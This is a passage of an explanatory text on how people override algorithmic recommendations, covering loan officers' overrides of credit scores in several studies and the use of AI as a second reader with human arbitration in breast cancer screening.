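Checking single files is less effective at finding bias, because an officer can give a respectable reason for each decision. An officer might overlook a short credit history when the applicant is German and treat it as decisive when the applicant is Italian. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides to detect such patterns, and the lender could compare how officers treat similar applicants from different groups. The lender would need many decisions per officer before a difference meant much.

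Outcomes are also more informative in large numbers. If an officer has approved a hundred applicants against the model's advice and expected 15 to default, 17 defaults are no cause for concern, but 35 are. The lender can use such a record to decide whether she needs training or narrower authority to override. But if the lender judged her only on defaults, she would again learn to refuse people.

Reviews of reasoning also have a weakness, because they reward people who write well. An officer could learn to produce convincing paragraphs, or have an AI write them, without opening the payslips. Asking for checkable facts would make this harder. A note such as "Annual income entered as €3,000; March payslips show €3,000 a month" takes less time to write than a paragraph about the applicant's circumstances, and a colleague can verify it in a minute.

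Under a scheme like this, an officer's penalty might be 1 for a mistaken but careful override and 5 for a careless acceptance. If the extra effort is also counted as 1, the threshold is 33 per cent. The scheme only works if officers believe it, because C in the formula is the penalty they expect, even if the written policy sets a different one. To convince them, the lender could show them a few past overrides that ended in default, with the officer's reasons and the reviewer's conclusion that the decision had been sound.

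## What do lenders' overrides of credit scores show?

Lenders can check whether an override was right more easily than most employers can, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Researchers have used lenders' records to study when people improve on a credit model's decisions and when they make them worse. The results vary widely, partly because the researchers examined very different jobs.

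### Scores and cutoffs

To build a credit scoring model, a lender uses past loans to find which facts about borrowers, such as income or missed payments, were associated with repayment. The care worker's lender expresses the score as a percentage chance of repayment. Other lenders use points, and some use the probability of default, where a higher number means a riskier loan.

The *cutoff* is the score below which the lender normally refuses. Suppose a €5,000 loan earns the lender €500 if the borrower repays and loses it €2,000 on average if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the lender breaks even when

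p × 500 = (1 − p) × 2,000

which gives p = 2,000 ÷ 2,500, or 80 per cent. An applicant with a score of 85 would earn the lender €125 on average, and one with a score of 75 would cost it the same amount.

A *low-side override* approves an applicant whose score is below the cutoff. A *high-side override* refuses one whose score is above it.

| Applicant | Score | What the officer found | Decision | Type |
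|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91 | Nothing unusual | Approve | No override |
| Student | 52 | Nothing to offset the low score | Refuse | No override |
| Care worker | 75 | Six years in both jobs | Approve | Low-side override |
| Electrician | 88 | Payslips that look forged | Refuse | High-side override |
| Café owner | 83 | Takings that collapse every winter | Approve half the amount | Change of terms |

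The care worker scored 40 until the officer corrected her income. That correction was not an override, because the model then rescored her with the right figure. But officers can also adjust the data until a score passes the cutoff, much as some Polish advisers chose answers to get the profile they wanted. A lender that counts only overrides will miss this, so it also needs a record of who changed which figure and why.

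### How lenders keep track of overrides

For each override, lenders commonly require the officer to pick a *reason code* from a list, such as "suspected fraud" or "income not captured by the model". If a third of low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who scored below the cutoff) carry the same code, the model probably needs fixing. The codes are less useful if the list includes "other" and officers choose it whenever they are busy.

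Approval limits give senior staff more authority to override. A lender might let a junior officer override the score by up to five points on loans of up to €5,000, and a branch manager by up to fifteen points on loans of up to €25,000. Larger or riskier cases go to a *credit committee*, a small group that usually includes the officer who dealt with the applicant and someone more senior.

Managers also watch override rates, which depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose 900 of the lender's 1,200 daily applicants score 80 or more and 300 score less. If officers approve 30 of the 300 and refuse 18 of the 900, the low-side override rate is 10 per cent and the high-side rate is 2 per cent. But as a share of all 912 approved loans, the 30 low-side overrides are only about 3 per cent.

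Once the loans have run for a year or two, the lender can compare the low-side overrides with the rest. The overrides will usually default more often than loans above the cutoff, but they may still have been good decisions. Suppose officers approve 100 borrowers with scores of about 75, and 83 repay, compared with 92 of every 100 above the cutoff. The officers picked people who repaid more often than the model predicted and more often than the 80 per cent the lender needs to break even, so the lender earned €7,500 on loans it would normally have refused.

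High-side overrides are much harder to judge, because someone who never got a loan has no repayment record. Suppose officers refuse 100 applicants with scores of about 90. The lender can't tell from its records whether it gave up €25,000 in profit because the model was right about them, or saved €50,000 because the officers were right and only 60 would have repaid.

To find out, the lender could approve a random sample of these applicants anyway. It should exclude anyone an officer suspects of fraud. If the officers were right, about 12 of 30 such loans would default instead of 3, which would cost the lender about €15,000 but make the answer fairly clear. The lender could also ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those loans may have had different terms.

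### What regulators expect

The EU has unusually specific rules on overrides for banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Under Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (2013), such a bank must document when staff may override a rating and who may approve this. It must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans later perform, both overall and for each person. These rules concern the risk grade used in the capital calculation, so an officer who approves the care worker's application but leaves her grade unchanged has not overridden a rating in this sense.

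In the United States, discrimination is a major legal concern with overrides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, among other characteristics, and a neutral score offers little protection if officers make exceptions mainly for one group. If officers approved 12 per cent of low-scoring white applicants but only 6 per cent of low-scoring Black applicants, the white applicants might have had better grounds for an exception, but the lender would need good records to show it. The fair-lending examination procedures that US regulators issued in 2009 treat unclear guidance on overrides and relatively high override rates as warning signs.

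Banks now have less official advice on managing overrides. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, retired its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models in April 2026, when US regulators replaced their guidance on model risk. The 1997 guidance had also covered overrides. Fair-lending law still applies, so banks have as much reason as before to track who gets an exception.

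### Traffic lights at German banks

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) describe how staff work with automated recommendations for consumer loans in Germany. They held a round table with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

A front-desk adviser enters the applicant's details, and a set of rules produces a green, yellow or red light. Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the rules give no clear answer, so the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently. The analyst therefore never sees a wrong green or red light unless an adviser notices the mistake.

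The analyst's freedom also matters legally. Züger and colleagues cite a ruling about Schufa, a German credit bureau, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered how strongly a lender's decision draws on a score. The decision still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the recommendation.

Advisers sometimes work around the system when a case does not fit its fields. One described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered those months, but the system counted him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that the bank processed entirely by hand.

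Both exceptions sound sensible, but the interviews also include weaker reasons for refusing people. One adviser had heard colleagues turn down a business customer because somebody in the same sector had once defaulted. According to a financial researcher, one bank will refuse a consumer loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling.

Züger and colleagues also found that staff often misunderstood the system, and some called it AI although it followed fixed rules. The researchers expect an employee whose bonus depends on lending volume to take more risks than one judged on the accuracy of their forecasts. The study did not measure whether any of this made decisions better or worse, and people who work in lending have reason to value their own judgement.

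### A Chinese lender that brought back its officers

More detailed evidence comes from a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. Loan officers assessed applications until 2020, and an AI model made all the decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. A cap on interest rates made it harder for the company to charge risky borrowers enough interest, and the AI refused too many applications for the company to grow. The company therefore hired new officers to make the final decisions.

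Chen and colleagues describe this arrangement in a paper from December 2025. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer who helped with the application. The loan officer can change every part of the recommendation.

The study covers 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024. Officers lent more than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan on average, against 126,947), at a lower interest rate (14.5 per cent against 18.2) and for longer (25 months against 17). The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these loans. This figure differs from the low-side override rate, which is the share of the AI's refusals that officers reversed.

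Chen and colleagues measured what officers contributed to each loan as its profit minus the profit they estimated for the AI's terms, divided by the amount borrowed. In their worked example, the officer's terms earned 5,933 yuan on a loan of 100,000 and the AI's would have earned 3,491, so the officer added 2.44 per cent of the amount borrowed.

On average, officers reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount borrowed. Yet they did better than the AI's terms in 52 per cent of cases, and the median effect was almost zero. A small number of very bad results pulled the average down. Even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values, the worst result was a loss of 27 per cent and the best a gain of 11 per cent.

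Officers did better when they had learned something not in the data. Chen and colleagues looked for such soft information in the officers' written comments. One officer noted that the client had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff, and another that a client's son was willing to help pay the interest. For each feature, the table shows how many percentage points higher or lower an officer's effect on profit was on loans with that feature than on other loans. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

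| Feature | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.86 | +0.41* | +1.34 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.60 | +0.42* | +0.84 |
| Officer and borrower from same province | −1.05 | −1.58 | −0.40* |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.70 | −0.55 | −1.01 |
| Last working hour on Friday | −0.63 | −0.91 | −0.23* |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.39 | −1.01 | −2.03 |
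| Officer has little experience of the industry | −0.68 | −0.43 | −1.34 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.24 | about 0* | −0.65 |

Targets probably explain some of the losses. Officers who approved more loans were likely to get a higher bonus, and a large screen in their meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. They did worse on the 55 per cent of loans they handled while behind their colleagues. Personal ties also seem to have made them lenient. Officers did worse on loans to borrowers from their own province, and on loans where they accepted an interest rate at or below the one the customer officer had suggested.

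The complexity of the case mattered more than the officer's tiredness. When an applicant has several loans, the officer has to work out which lender gets paid first and whether the business can repay the total, and the AI is well suited to combining that much data. Busy hours had a small effect, which was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Each factor explains little of the variation between loans.

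Until 1 July 2024 the company did not explicitly consider the quality of officers' loans when it assessed them. From that date it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, several kinds of soft information helped more, and shared origins and Friday afternoons no longer made a clear difference. But being behind colleagues did more harm, perhaps because half of the assessment still depended on how many loans officers approved. Complex applications and busy hours also did more harm, which may mean that officers found it tiring to assess applications more carefully.

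The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so other events in 2024 could have contributed to the results. The study also leaves out loans that had not yet matured, so the loans it includes from later in the year probably had shorter terms.

### How the estimate depends on its assumptions

Nobody knows what the company would have earned from the AI's terms. When the AI would have refused a borrower, the December paper assumed that the borrower would have paid the interest rate the AI recommended, which was often very high. In the May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues assumed instead that the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average rate. On that assumption, officers increased profit by 0.2 per cent on average and did better in 57 per cent of cases.

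The newer assumption seems more realistic, because following the AI would have meant refusing these borrowers. But one assumption can turn a loss into a gain, so the average is weak evidence of whether the company was right to bring officers back, particularly as neither version subtracts their wages. The findings about ties, targets and complexity are more reliable, because they go in the same direction in both versions. In the revision, officers also did worse when they asked for data that the AI had already processed, which suggests overconfidence, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included the other factors.

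In a discussion of the work by Chen and colleagues, Miao Liu of Boston College finds another assumption more troubling. The estimate assumes that anyone who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose an officer lends a shop owner twice the recommended amount and she defaults because she can't afford the repayments. The calculation then counts the AI's smaller loan as a default too, which hides the most harmful kind of mistake.

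The sample also contains only approved loans, so it omits high-side overrides, in which officers refused applicants the AI had approved. Liu suspects that this makes soft information look more valuable than it is, because the comments in the study mostly record favourable facts. An officer who hears that an applicant's daughters will support the business may approve the loan, which then enters the data, but if the officer hears something worrying and refuses, there is no repayment record to test that decision. Liu suggests that the researchers report how many applicants were refused in this way. If the share is below 5 per cent, the omission matters little, but at 20 to 30 per cent it would be serious.

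### Car loans without a human underwriter

A US car lender removed people from half of its decisions. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that loans underwritten by its algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit than those underwritten by people and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results worsened sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

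These percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are smaller. In earlier slides on the same experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) report a profit rate of 26.4 per cent for the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points more for the algorithm's. Default rates differed by 1.6 percentage points. The algorithm also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. The comparison is strong because the lender randomly assigned about two million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

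The underwriters did particularly badly just below one of the lender's cutoffs, which restricted high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, or $12,500 for a $10,000 car. Underwriters had to compete with other lenders for each loan, and just below the cutoff they could offer risky borrowers a competitive price without asking for an exception. They approved many such loans, at lower interest rates than the algorithm charged. Three years later, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points lower for the algorithm's loans than for the underwriters'. Because the underwriters had kept to the rule, a report on overrides would not have revealed the problem.

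The experiment compares people alone with an algorithm alone, so it does not measure overrides. An underwriter who could see the algorithm's price might have done better than either, or might have undercut that price to win the loan.

### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can depart from a model more easily. They worked with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. The company Credit2B gave the suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, a random half of the suppliers could use an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit.

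Many suppliers required a Credit2B report before they would approve credit. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report, so staff could depart from the model and still have the report they needed. Staff with the slider soon departed from the model more often or by larger amounts than staff at suppliers without one. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total.

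Credit risk improved more for suppliers with the slider than for the others, but the extra improvement came only from customers that were private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no clear difference for other customers, probably because the model already had most of the useful information about them. Where suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse risks but also received more orders. The extra sales may have been worth the loss on credit.

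The data end in February 2019, three months after the slider appeared, which is too soon for many bad debts to show. Credit2B's system did not save the slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

### Credit committees in Colombia

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a trial at the Colombian bank BancaMia that introduced a credit score to people who had been deciding on loans without one. The bank's loan officers visit small businesses and estimate their income, for instance by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discusses the application. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

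For four months, a random draw in eight branches assigned each application to one of three groups. The committee saw no score for the first group and a score for the second. For the third, it had to make a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Committees without a score left 11 per cent of applications undecided. A score reduced this by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42 per cent. With a score, committees also spent longer on each application, about 5.4 minutes instead of 4.7, and the extra time went mainly to difficult cases. The true effect may be larger, because members apparently learned to guess the scores within about two months and then decided more of the unscored applications too.

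In the group with provisional decisions, three quarters of the improvement came before the committee saw the score, and members almost never changed their minds after seeing it. The bank calculated the score from the same application file, so it contained no new facts. The score seems to have worked mainly by making committees use information they already had.

The bonus scheme may explain why they had not done so before. Bonuses depended on the number, size and repayment of the branch's loans, regardless of who had made the decision, so committee members did not lose any bonus by passing a hard case to the regional manager. When they expected a score, members may have worried about looking like poor judges, or felt safer because the score might support their decision. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

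Branches with scores also had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches without them. This somewhat supports asking officers to decide before they see a score. They may examine the file more carefully if they expect their decision to be compared with the score, even if the score then changes few of their decisions.

### Why the results differ

The four studies compare different things, and the people in them had different information, incentives and powers.

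| Study | Comparison | Extra information | Incentives | What people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' terms with the AI's | Interview | Number of approvals, later also defaults | Approval, amount, interest rate, length |
| Jansen and colleagues | People alone with an algorithm alone | Probably little | Winning loans from competitors | Approval and price |
| Costello and colleagues | More discretion with less | Regular dealings with customers | Not observed, but suppliers also gain from sales | Amount |
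| Paravisini and Schoar | Committees with and without a score | Visits to the business | Number, size and repayment of loans | Approval, amount, length |

People helped most where they had information the model lacked. The suppliers had traded with firms about which there was little public information, and the Chinese officers could ask an applicant about a lawsuit. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such information, and most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

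Lenders often send difficult cases to people, but a case can be difficult because the model has too little information or because there are many facts to weigh. When a firm has no accounts, the model lacks information, and a supplier who has dealt with the firm for years may know better. Algorithms did better than people in both China and the United States when there was more to weigh, as with a borrower who has a bankruptcy, three other loans and a high debt. A lender that sends every complex file to an officer may therefore be giving people the cases they handle worst. In the field experiment that Arizona State University described, too, the gains came from correcting a small set of errors rather than from frequent disagreement.

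Incentives can cancel out the benefit of knowing more. Chinese loan officers from the same province as the borrower may have understood the business better, but they still did worse. Most of this gap disappeared after the company began to count defaults, which suggests that the officers could have judged these borrowers more soberly all along.

An officer who can change the amount of a loan can act on a doubt that would not justify refusing it. At a score of 75, the care worker's loan of €5,000 would lose the lender €125 on average. Lending her €2,500 would halve the possible gain and the possible loss, and so halve the average loss. But if the smaller instalments raised her chance of repaying to 82 per cent, the lender would expect to earn €25. The Colombian committees changed the amount in 92 per cent of the loans they approved and rejected hardly anyone.

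The same power leaves more room for expensive mistakes. At the Chinese company, differences in loan amount explained far more of the gap between the officers' profits and the AI's than differences in interest rate or loan length. A lender could require a colleague's agreement before an officer raises the amount by more than, say, a quarter. That would limit the damage from bad judgements but also slow down some useful ones, since the suppliers with the slider made their largest changes when they raised a customer's limit.

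## What happens when AI replaces one of two readers in breast screening?

Breast screening programmes can check more of their decisions than lenders, who find out whether an override was right only if the applicant got a loan. Most women sent home after screening come back for another mammogram (a breast X-ray) two or three years later, and cancer registries record those who are diagnosed with cancer in between. European programmes also have long experience with disagreement between reviewers, because two people normally read every mammogram. Several countries are now testing whether AI can take over one of those readings.

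### Two readers and a panel

In *double reading*, two readers judge the same mammogram, usually independently. Each decides whether the programme should recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a panel settles it. Some centres also send a panel every case that both readers flagged for recall.

Using two readers is expensive, but it removes several of the usual obstacles to disagreement. Each reader records her own answer, which takes no longer if it differs from her colleague's. She does not have to notice a colleague's mistake, decide whether it is worth raising and then raise it with somebody more senior. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches relies on a similar idea, but there a disagreement means that nobody acts on the match. Screening needs a third step to resolve disagreements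 because either answer can harm the woman if it is wrong.

In practice, the second reader could see the first reader's decision in four of the five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In Germany, both readers and a head radiologist attend the meeting that settles the readers' disagreement, so the readers may still have to defend their views in front of a superior. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme where the most experienced radiologist arbitrated and could have been one of the two readers who disagreed.

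Readers also need a lot of practice, because cancer is rare among the women they screen. The British programme's traditional minimum is 5,000 mammograms a year, meant to maintain readers' skills. At the detection rate in Kelly and colleagues' study, about 8 per 1,000, that many mammograms would include about 40 cancers. Readers who met the programme's standards in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, an older British study, averaged more than 5,000 a year. But the accredited readers in a 2026 study read between 2,300 and 15,000, so not all of them reach the minimum.

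### Four roles for the AI

Researchers have studied AI in four roles, which differ in who sees its result and who has the last word.

| Role of the AI | Who sees its result, and when | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The panel, after the human reader has decided | The panel |
| Sorting cases into single or double reading | The readers, before or while they read | The reader, or a panel if the case goes to one |
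| Clearing low-risk cases alone | No human reader | Nobody, because no human looks at the image |
| Safety check | A reader or panel, after people have judged the image normal | That reader or panel |

As second reader, the AI can send a woman to the panel but cannot recall her against the panel's judgement. It has more influence when it agrees with the human reader. If both classify an image as normal, nobody else looks at it. At centres that send only disagreements to the panel, the reader and the AI can also recall a woman without the panel if they agree.

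When AI sorts cases, it determines how many people read each image and can influence what they conclude, although its own assessment doesn't count as a reading. The Swedish trial MASAI tested this arrangement and provides the strongest evidence on AI in screening, because it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read the rest, about 7 per cent. Readers could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to finish reading before they switched on the AI's marks around suspicious areas. The researchers wanted the scores to influence readers, so that they would overlook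 fewer cancers in high-risk images and recall fewer healthy women with low-risk ones.

AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group with ordinary double reading. It needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and the recall rate was not significantly higher.

The later results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results rule out a large increase, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers found by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8 per cent for screening without it.

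These rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. So many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer a round earlier can still make treatment easier.

Germany's PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested a safety check in the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software with AI. If a radiologist using the software judged an image normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, the safety check showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning. The other radiologist did not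 see it unless they also used the software.

The warning appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom had cancer, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers. After adjustment, detection was 17.6 per cent higher with AI. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's, because the radiologists decided when to use the software.

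PRAIM also estimates what would happen if AI cleared low-risk cases alone. The software tagged 57 per cent of mammograms as normal. If no human had read those, cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. But radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had tagged as normal, and found cancer in 20 of them. A programme might reasonably accept that trade-off, but no reader would then be in a position to disagree with the AI about an image it had cleared.

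AI can also serve as a safety check after both human readers have finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine double reading had not recalled. Reviewers re-examined these cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

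### AI as the second reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and could see the AI's findings. The researchers could therefore compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2023), led to 4 per cent fewer recalls.

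*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed British evidence. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google, took old mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI. They had 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it, with and without AI as the second reader. The researchers knew which women developed cancer in the 39 months after the mammogram.

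Arbitration by real people made a large difference. Kelly and colleagues, who studied the same AI, had estimated that, before arbitration, using it as second reader would increase detection by 18 to 20 per cent. In Warren and colleagues' study, the increase after arbitration was small and not statistically significant.

In the table, the result with AI comes first.

| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate | Human readings before arbitration |
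|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (sorting) | 105,915 | 6.4 against 5.0 | 2.1% against 1.9% | 44% fewer |
| ScreenTrustCAD (second reader) | about 55,000 | about 4% more | 4% lower | 50% fewer |
| PRAIM (safety check and "normal" tags) | 461,818 | 6.7 against 5.7 | 3.7% against 3.8% | No change |
| Warren and colleagues (second reader) | 45,602 | 7.8 against 7.6 | 3.9% against 4.2% | 50% fewer |
| GEMINI (safety check) | 10,889 | 10.7 against 9.7 | 11% higher | No change |

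The rows do not rank the four roles, because the studies used different software and the screening programmes differ. For instance, British centres screen women every three years, and Swedish centres every eighteen months to two years.

### How much work moves to the panel

Using AI as the second reader reduces the number of human readings but creates more disagreements. At the London centre where the arbitration panel saw only disagreements, the share of cases going to arbitration rose from 3.9 to 9.4 per cent. At the other centre, where the panel already saw every case that either reader flagged, it rose from 11.3 to 13.8 per cent.

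Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women. With two readers and a two-person panel for 4 per cent of cases, it needs

100,000 × 2 + 4,000 × 2 = 208,000 human readings

With one reader plus AI, and 12 per cent of cases going to the panel, it needs

100,000 + 12,000 × 2 = 124,000 human readings

That saves 84,000 readings, or about 40 per cent. But a panel case takes longer than an ordinary reading, and Warren and colleagues assume that arbitration takes about five times as long. If each panel case uses as much staff time as five readings, the programme with two readers needs the equivalent of 220,000 readings, and the saving depends much more on the arbitration rate.

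| Cases going to the panel with AI | Saving in readings | Saving in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48% | 45% |
| 8% | 44% | 36% |
| 12% | 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 33% | 9% |

If 12 per cent of cases went to the panel and each of its two members took five times as long as an ordinary reader, the saving in staff time would be only 8 per cent. The AI also cannot read every mammogram. Google's system excluded 8.7 per cent of women, including those with breast implants, who would still need two human readers. In the example, that adds about 8,700 readings and reduces the first saving from 40 to about 36 per cent.

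How many readings are saved also depends on the size of the arbitration panel. De Vries and colleagues simulated combining a safety check with AI as second reader for cases that the first reader and the AI both judged normal. This saved 31 per cent of readings with one arbiter, 25 per cent with two and 19 per cent with three.

A centre may also misjudge how often its AI will disagree with human readers. Kelly and colleagues ran an AI in the background at two London services in 2023, using thresholds based largely on older mammograms. It flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. If the AI had been a real second reader, its flags would have overloaded the panels from the first day.

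Centres can set the AI's threshold for flagging cases to suit their staff. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* describes a clinic that added an AI check after double reading. Because the clinic had limited capacity, it lowered the share of cases the AI flagged from 11.2 per cent in the last pilot to 7.4 per cent before routine use began. The threshold also determines which possible cancers the reviewers never consider.

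Replacing one reader with AI may reduce work for some staff and add to it for others. Some British services let specially trained radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. If AI replaces a radiographer in these services, it saves radiologists no time and gives them more cases to arbitrate. Britain already has about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues.

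MASAI avoided this problem. Its panels saw 3.8 per cent of cases read with AI and 3.7 per cent of those read without it, because a high AI score did not automatically send a case to them. But this also means that, for most women, a single radiologist settled any disagreement with the AI.

### How panels treat the AI's vote

Panels reject most cases that only the AI has flagged. In ScreenTrustCAD, they recalled 4.6 per cent of these women, compared with 14.2 per cent of those whom a single radiologist had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. In Aberdeen, reviewers recalled 4.1 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI.

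Of the women the Swedish panels recalled because of the AI, 22 per cent had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those recalled because of one radiologist. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panels would therefore recall 46 and find about ten cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers for every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist.

The panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence when the flag came from the AI. Panels that treated both kinds of flag alike could also have produced these figures if the AI's flags included a few fairly clear cancers and many obvious false alarms, while the radiologists' flags were mostly borderline. The figures also leave out cancers in women whom the panels did not recall.

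Warren and colleagues found that panels overruled the AI in 2,307 cases where the woman stayed free of cancer and in 93 where she had or developed it. Of the 93 cancers, 13 were originally found by routine screening, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. The figures include some women flagged by both the AI and the first human reader, as well as those flagged by the AI alone.

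About one in 26 of the women in these overruled cases therefore had cancer within 39 months, compared with one in 63 of all the women in the study. An AI flag still meant a higher risk even after the panels dismissed it. But recalling all 2,400 women would have meant testing about 25 healthy women for each one with cancer. Among the women the panels recalled, the ratio was about four to one.

Some of the 93 dismissals were also more reasonable than they look. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20 it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas. Only 24 cases had correct marks and no others. The screen did not show the AI's confidence in each mark, so the panel could not tell high-confidence marks from low-confidence ones.

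The panels did not reserve this treatment for the AI. The study included 371 women with cancers that routine screening had missed at the time. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| First judgements by | Flagged by at least one reader | Recalled by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 51 | 21 |
| One human reader and AI | 124 | 31 |

The panels recalled 41 per cent of the women flagged by people (first row) and 25 per cent of those flagged by the AI (second row), so they rejected most of the early warnings from both. Because the AI often marked the wrong place, the lower recall rate for its warnings does not prove that the panels were prejudiced against it.

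Panels seem to treat the AI's flag as a reason to look again, but to give it less weight than a colleague's opinion. That is sensible if most flags are false alarms, but it can turn into a habit of dismissing them. In Aberdeen, 63 per cent of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. Reviewers recalled fewer than 1 per cent of the women in these quick reviews, but still found three of the 11 cancers this way.

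This problem differs from the one in the mammography experiment with planted wrong advice, where radiologists often followed the AI. In screening, nearly every image is normal, and readers can compare it with earlier images. Under MASAI's instructions, radiologists were supposed to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of these women.

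Panels might do better with a third option besides recalling a woman or waiting three years to screen her again. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups. If a panel dismisses a flag, the woman could, for example, come back after one year, though their study did not test this.

### Who should arbitrate, and what should they know?

It seems best to choose arbiters who have not yet judged the case, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. This matters more when AI is the second reader, because if the human reader sits on the panel, she can argue for her own view, while nobody there has a similar reason to defend the AI's result. A new arbiter should also be easier to find then, since only one person has read the mammogram.

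Whether arbiters should know which reader was the AI is a harder question. Knowing helps if the AI has particular weaknesses. Google's system did not compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, so it could flag a harmless spot that had looked the same for six years. In Aberdeen, the reason reviewers gave for 54 per cent of their dismissals was that nothing notable had changed. Of the 21 London readers who completed a survey, 12 thought the AI unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits).

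Knowing that a flag came from an AI could also lead a panel to discount good flags along with bad ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that final decisions were correct in 80.8 per cent of cases when an AI had read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist had. The second readers knew whether the first reader was an AI. But this AI was also less accurate than the radiologists, so the difference may have nothing to do with the second readers' attitude to AI.

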